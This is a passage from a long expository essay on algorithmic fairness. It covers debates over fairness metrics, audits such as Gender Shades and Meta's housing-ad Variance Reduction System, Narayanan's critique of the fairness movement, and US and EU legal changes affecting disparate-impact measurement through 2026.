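| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves with each row, but the fairest row by that measure has by far the widest spread of jail time. The evidence on race is more mixed than Kasy and Abebe suggest. The gap in jail time between the races rises from 12 days to about 23 and then stays there, though they write that inequality between the races grows at every step. Some of the extra spread may also come from the design of the last scenario, which gives every defendant a score of either 1 or 10. The estimates also assume that no unrecorded factor affected both scores and jail time.

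They propose estimating an algorithm's effect on inequality in the whole population. This resembles Corbett-Davies and Goel's advice to judge policies by their consequences, but it focuses on the welfare of the people affected. Kasy later conceded that bias is still worth studying, as one mechanism that produces inequality and a place to intervene.

### Four roles for technical work

The most direct reply came in January 2020, when *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) answered critics including Powles and Nissenbaum. Two of its six authors, Kleinberg and Raghavan, had helped prove the impossibility theorem, and Abebe went on to write the critique with Kasy later that year, so the two sides overlap. The paper accepts that fixing a decision can become a substitute for reform, as when a college equalises its admission offers and nobody improves the high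 schools. It argues that technical work can still play four roles in helping people who want fundamental change.

One role is diagnostic. Latanya Sweeney showed that advertisements mentioning arrests appeared more often when people searched for first names common among African Americans. Abebe and colleagues also count fairness metrics as diagnostics, although researchers often present them as solutions. They acknowledge that a diagnostic can become a target, as with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. The rule treats selecting one group at less than 80% of another group's rate as strong evidence of unlawful discrimination. An employer who hires 50% of male applicants and 39% of female applicants falls short, but hiring one more woman per hundred female applicants would meet the threshold. The rule began as a warning sign, but some employers now enforce the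 ratio strictly while overlooking other kinds of discrimination.

Technical work can also act as a "formalizer", because a programmer has to specify what an institution wants. At a bail hearing, the legal question is whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone. Some pretrial tools instead predict any missed court date, and many people miss court because they have no transport or get the date wrong. Once the target is explicit, opponents can challenge it. Abebe and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees an open debate about the target. Designers tend to use whatever data are available, which can leave out values that are hard to quantify and direct attention to the faults of individuals instead of institutions.

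In the role of "rebuttal", researchers show what technology cannot do. Abebe and colleagues use the example of the impossibility theorem, which shows a limit of risk scoring itself that no better algorithm can remove, whereas a flaw in COMPAS shows only that COMPAS is flawed. The danger is that people who hear that a tool works badly will try to make it work well. Kevin Haggerty had noticed this in debates about surveillance cameras, whose opponents argued that the cameras were ineffective and so invited better ones. Powles and Nissenbaum raised a similar worry about facial recognition, and Abebe and colleagues grant that the best alternative to a bad algorithm may be no algorithm.

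Green, by contrast, thinks a reformer who runs into the same theorem has probably chosen the wrong reform. The conflict between metrics is most troubling when members of an oppressed group are more likely to have some trait, such as a high risk of arrest, and policy punishes people for that trait. Changing either condition would remove the dilemma or make it matter less. Abebe and colleagues count the theorem as a contribution of formal work, while Green thinks the dilemma seems so intractable only because formal work treats decisions in isolation.

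Neither conclusion follows from the mathematics alone. The theorem applies equally to diabetes screening, where base rates also differ and few people would want doctors to stop estimating risk. It gives no reason to prefer judges to software. The case against pretrial risk scores depends on a further premise, that jailing people for what they might do is wrong or does too much harm. Quantitative work can help assess that premise. Barocas and colleagues describe a study in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being detained and being the victim of a crime and concluded that pretrial detention is essentially never justified.

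The fourth role is "synecdoche", in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* describes automated systems for welfare, housing and child protection, but its real subject is poverty. Abebe and colleagues think many people who would not read a book on poverty policy will read one about algorithms. The risk is that readers will blame the software and overlook the poverty.

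The reply answers the charge that technical work can only support existing systems. When US immigration authorities planned software to predict which visa applicants would contribute to society, computing researchers wrote that no method could do this reliably, and the agency later dropped the plan. Research on error rates in facial recognition, together with the advocacy that followed, led several governments to restrict the technology, so in that case work on bias helped raise the question of whether to use a system at all. Kalluri's complaint, published six months later, is harder to answer, because in all four roles experts do most of the work, and the people a system is used to judge benefit only if somebody acts on the results.

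### The textbook's defence of studying discrimination

Barocas and colleagues concede in the preface to their textbook that the study of discrimination neglects laws, infrastructure and education and encourages people to adjust algorithms. They suggest that a county might do better to provide transport and child care than to predict who will miss court.

They continue to study discrimination partly because a claim of it puts pressure on a particular decision-maker. No single school is responsible for good teachers preferring wealthy districts, but a firm that recruits through its employees' friends can change its own practice. In one study the textbook cites, predominantly white firms that used referrals were nearly 75% less likely to hire a Black worker than if they had used newspaper advertisements.

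Small interventions may also be more feasible than structural ones. New York City cut the share of defendants in low-level cases who missed court from 41% to 26% with a clearer summons form and text-message reminders. This result supports the general argument for modest reforms, but it did not depend on a fairness metric.

Barocas and colleagues add that studying a rule can include studying its context. Texas, for example, guarantees a place at its state universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class. The rule makes campuses more racially diverse only because the high schools are segregated, so nobody could understand its effect from its wording alone.

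Their eighth chapter gives a fuller demonstration, using a study co-written by current and former Uber employees that found female drivers earned 7% less per hour than male drivers. The study traced the gap to experience, location and driving speed, and found no discrimination by customers or by the matching algorithm, which ignores gender. Barocas and colleagues accept the figures but dispute the interpretation. Women left the platform much more often than men, perhaps because passengers harassed them, a possibility the study did not investigate. Uber could make harassment easier to report and teach every driver the strategies that experienced drivers use, without first settling whether the gap counts as discrimination. This answers Green better than the preface does, because the analysis moves from one company's pay gap to the conditions that produced it.

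The textbook concedes that none of its three basic kinds of metric can establish that a system is fair. Nor is any of them a suitable target to optimise, because a system can satisfy any one of them and still be blatantly unfair. The textbook recommends using metrics as diagnostics and opposes treating them as constraints, "at least in the first instance", which leaves room for a constraint later. It also says that only a small fraction of useful interventions are technical. Narayanan goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), where he questions the whole debate about making algorithms fair.

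The textbook builds on a talk by Kalluri and largely agrees with the critique from power. When a child protection agency scores incoming calls by computer, its managers can make the whole agency stricter overnight by changing a cutoff, where they once had to retrain hundreds of caseworkers. Families lose the chance to plead their case, and caseworkers lose discretion. But discretion also leaves room for prejudice. The textbook reports that when lenders took it away from their loan officers, approvals of minority and low-income applicants rose by nearly 30%, and predictions of default became more accurate. Shifting power towards the top can therefore benefit the people a system judges, which one would not expect from the critics' general argument.

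### Measuring power

Formal methods can also be applied to power itself. Kasy and Abebe propose working backwards from an institution's decisions to the people whose welfare it implicitly values. Suppose an institution gives some benefit to a person with features x whenever

ω(x) × (expected gain to that person) > c

where c is the cost and ω(x) is the weight the institution places on that person's gain. Anyone who can see the decisions and estimate the gains can put limits on the weights. If a training programme costs $1,000 per place, admits someone who would gain $500 and rejects someone who would gain $2,000, it is acting as if the first person's weight were at least 2 and the second's at most 0.5. A dollar for the first person counts at least four times as much.

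Kasy and Abebe call these weights one measure of a person's effective social power. The label is too strong, since a charity may put a high weight on small children, who have no control over the charity. The weights show whom a rule favours but not who chose it, which Kasy and Abebe treat as a separate question about who owns and controls data and algorithms.

Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner measured something closer to control. In *Performative Power* (2022) they defined a firm's power by how much it can change the people who use its platform:

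P = the maximum, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is some fact about a user now, such as what the user buys, z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the firm took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. For example, suppose a changed purchase counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0. If a shopping site can change what 30 of every 100 customers buy by reordering its search results, its power over purchases is at least 0.3. It could be higher, because another action might change more purchases.

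Performative power is a measure designed for digital markets, where the usual tests of market power work badly because accounts are often free and nobody knows what a competitive market would look like. An investigator can estimate it by experiment, for any outcome and without a full model of the market. *Performative Prediction* (2023) acknowledges that the measure's legal relevance depends on how someone fills in the definition. A high value also does not show that the firm's influence is harmful.

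Measures like these answer the charge that formal work has nothing to contribute on power, but they do not give anyone the ability to refuse a system, which Kalluri demands, as do Powles and Nissenbaum. In the textbook's example, people gained that ability through politics, when civil liberties campaigners argued that communities should have a right to reject police facial recognition and won local bans. Targeted advertising has also met widespread opposition, but the people it affects do not form a community that could vote it out, and efforts to reject it have been much less successful.

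## 2019 to 2026: the practical record and Narayanan's change of mind

Barocas and colleagues recommend treating metrics as diagnostics, but this helps people only if institutions act on the results. Companies have sometimes acted, with the best-known cases in health care, face analysis and housing advertisements. These changes helped the people affected to very different degrees.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

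In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They studied records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large teaching hospital, where a score in the top 3% automatically marked a patient for the programme. At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

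The software's designers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked calibration against cost would have found little wrong. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. They calculated that removing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

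This is the label bias that worried Corbett-Davies and Goel, and the remedy was the one they favour, choosing a better outcome to predict. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it then tested a score that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. This result comes from a trial of a new model and does not measure how many Black patients later received more care.

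### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three software products that classify faces as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared error rates by sex and skin tone. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but often misclassified darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from two more companies.

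| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved, while the two companies new to the audit made errors on the scale of those in the original results. The companies were not randomly assigned to the audit, but the pattern suggests that publicity contributed to the improvement.

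Powles and Nissenbaum had feared that this kind of work would only produce better surveillance. The audited companies did make their software more accurate. But in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended or ruled out sales to American police. The protests probably influenced these decisions more than the audits did, though the audits had given campaigners figures to cite.

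### Meta's housing advertisements

When an advertiser aims a housing advertisement at a whole city, Meta's software decides which residents see it, and earlier audits had found that its choices could be skewed by race and sex. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department case by agreeing to build a Variance Reduction System, or VRS. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the metric it has to satisfy:

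V = ½ × the sum over groups g of |e(g) − d(g)|

Here e(g) is group g's share of all ad views among the people the advertiser could have reached, and d(g) is its share of views of this advertisement. If e(g) is 50% for men and d(g) is 40%, V is 10%, so a tenth of the advertisement's views would have to move from women to men. When V is too high, VRS alters the advertiser's bids in the auctions that decide who sees which advertisements. The settlement requires V to be at most 10% by race for 81% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and by sex for 91.7% of them. The metric resembles demographic parity.

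Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch VRS on. Meta does not allow unlabelled housing advertisements, so they advertised other things, including a hair product, university courses and golf. In the 18 pairs that measured race, V was above 10% every time without VRS and below 10% every time with it. The researchers had to estimate e(g) from the VRS advertisements, so some of this success is built into the method. Still, VRS brought advertisements for very different products to audiences with a similar racial mix.

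The settlement helped its intended beneficiaries less than these figures suggest. On average, VRS reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. The hair product advertisement would normally have gone mainly to Black women. In four of its six pairs, VRS lowered the number of viewers in both groups being compared, so neither group gained from the greater equality.

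The settlement's terms permit this because they count views instead of people. If men and women were equally represented among potential viewers, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. The terms also give every advertisement the same weight, however many people see it. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all views, so Meta could meet the 81% target by adjusting only the smaller advertisements, which received the other 21%. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta does this. An outside reviewer checks compliance, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the data.

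The researchers also tried splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The four campaigns generally reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that a constraint cannot improve on the best unconstrained policy, but much of the lost reach here came from how Meta chose to meet the constraint. Meta also voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, where it worked less well. The hair advertisement's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS, 43–44% Black when the advertisement was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit offer.

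### Narayanan's verdict on the movement

Narayanan names VRS as one of the few cases in which a company tackled a discriminatory algorithm, but he also points readers to Imana and colleagues' criticisms of it. His other examples are Amazon, which scrapped a résumé screener biased against women, and British police, who changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor areas. In the 2025 essay he calls co-writing the textbook an "exercise in disillusionment" and judges the fairness movement "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions.

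Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but a tool that scores people at random could also pass easily, because it would treat every group alike. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let outsiders test whether its product can identify good workers. Some products score applicants on a video interview, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested one video tool, digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate raised the score considerably.

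Narayanan thinks such hiring tools do harm even without a gap between groups, because they make people perform for a machine to get a job. Employers use them mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the engineers who build them. A metric that compares applicants for one job cannot detect this difference between jobs. He calls correcting the software's bias "a bandage for a bandage" because he suspects that employers do not know how to choose good staff and use the software to avoid admitting it.

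He gives three reasons why harms persist. Often a disparity results from a broken institution that needs its own reform movement. In other cases people have no way to appeal. In the 2010s, for instance, the Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal eventually brought down the government. Institutions are more willing to correct a statistical gap than to offer appeals, because appeals require staff and automation was supposed to reduce staffing costs.

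The remaining cases depend on political questions. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to qualify. People can devise a definition of fairness to justify almost any view of how far Amazon should narrow that gap. Narayanan thinks the public has to settle the question, and he criticises fairness researchers for not trying to change public opinion.

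Narayanan bases his verdict on examples and does not count successes and failures. He does not discuss the health-care algorithm or Gender Shades, and he grants that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. His hiring example is a good argument against auditing only for bias, but the validity test that was missing would itself be technical evaluation. Corbett-Davies and Goel had already asked institutions to check what their models predict and how well.

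### Algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the whole organisation that makes a decision, including its goals, rules, staff and the people it judges. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators rarely settle their values in advance and instead discover what they are willing to trade away by comparing particular policies. A predictive model needs its objective at the start, so the choice may fall to whoever is most persistent, or to programmers who pick whatever is easy to measure. Narayanan thinks this happened in organ transplantation, where maximising the benefit from each organ came to outweigh other moral considerations in the algorithms, with little public debate.

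The people who use a score also shape its effects. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson found that judges in mostly white rural counties had become more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, while Black and white defendants within the same county saw similar increases in release. Fairness metrics calculated from the scores alone would not have shown this disparity. Stevenson found it by comparing the outcomes of judges' decisions across groups, the same kind of comparison used in fairness metrics.

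Narayanan therefore keeps much of the technical programme. He wants more cost-benefit analysis, including studies of whether a welfare agency would do better to spend its money on helping more people than on predicting who needs help most. He credits the movement with forcing companies and governments to answer for their systems, and says none of the fixes he lists would have happened without public scrutiny and actual or threatened legal action. He also still supports using metrics as diagnostics. He recalls the textbook as saying that they should never be constraints, which is stricter than its actual wording.

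The essay appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume of paired debates edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli. The opposing chapter is "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. According to the editors, Mitchell considers fair algorithms a morally important aim but argues on technical grounds that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". They describe Narayanan as "also skeptical", so the two chapters don't simply argue for and against. Mitchell still seeks fairness in the algorithm, which Narayanan thinks is the wrong place to look. Mitchell's conclusion also leaves room for metrics, because a system that can never be perfectly fair can still become fairer.

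### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, makes a fairness metric a legal requirement. Employers may not use certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year and a public summary of the results. The audit must report each sex and racial group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8, the level set by the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

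Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found 13 separate audit reports. They could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

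The ratios are often unreliable, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio would be 0.53. If the tool instead advanced all 50 women, the ratio would be 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The method makes an extreme assumption, and the figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the rest.

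For tools that give scores, the law also requires the wrong metric. The audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. Two groups of 100 could each have 50 people above the median, for a ratio of 1, while the top 20 applicants included 15 from one group and 5 from the other, for a ratio of 0.33. Some audits did not use real applicants, and at least one relied on randomly generated scores.

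Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years. This record supports Narayanan's view that bias audits have become a ritual. It is weak evidence against measurement, though, because so few employers measured anything properly.

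Testing the tools directly can give researchers better evidence. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) asked language models to screen résumés while varying the signs of an applicant's race and sex. When they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably help. Suppressing the models' internal representations of race and sex reduced the gap to below 2.5%.

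An earlier study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested a different type of language model and found that it favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons. An employer therefore cannot assume which group a model will favour. These experiments also avoid the problem of infra-marginality, because they compare applicants who are otherwise identical and should have the same chance. They do not show whether the models choose good workers.

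### How far the law still relies on metrics

American employers have paid attention to selection rates largely because of disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a protected group. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact generally has to show that the test is related to the job. The metric thus works as a diagnostic that triggers the validity check Narayanan finds missing.

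The federal government is now dismantling this system. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. Narayanan recalls that his co-author Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw them that way.

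Other agencies have followed. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC voted in July to propose ending the reports in which employers disclose the race and sex of their staff. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to defend the reports. Losing them could also complicate New York's hiring audits, because Local Law 144 takes its racial categories from the federal form used for them.

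National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves Title VII in place and that people can still bring disparate-impact claims privately or under state law. Since January 2026, Illinois has also prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer that stops measuring selection rates because federal agencies have lost interest could still lose a lawsuit.

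The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but the Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or a permitted gap between groups. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, which addresses part of Narayanan's complaint about procedure. He calls the Act's approach comprehensive but thinks it may produce only "compliance theater". Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for systems such as hiring tools until as late as December 2027.
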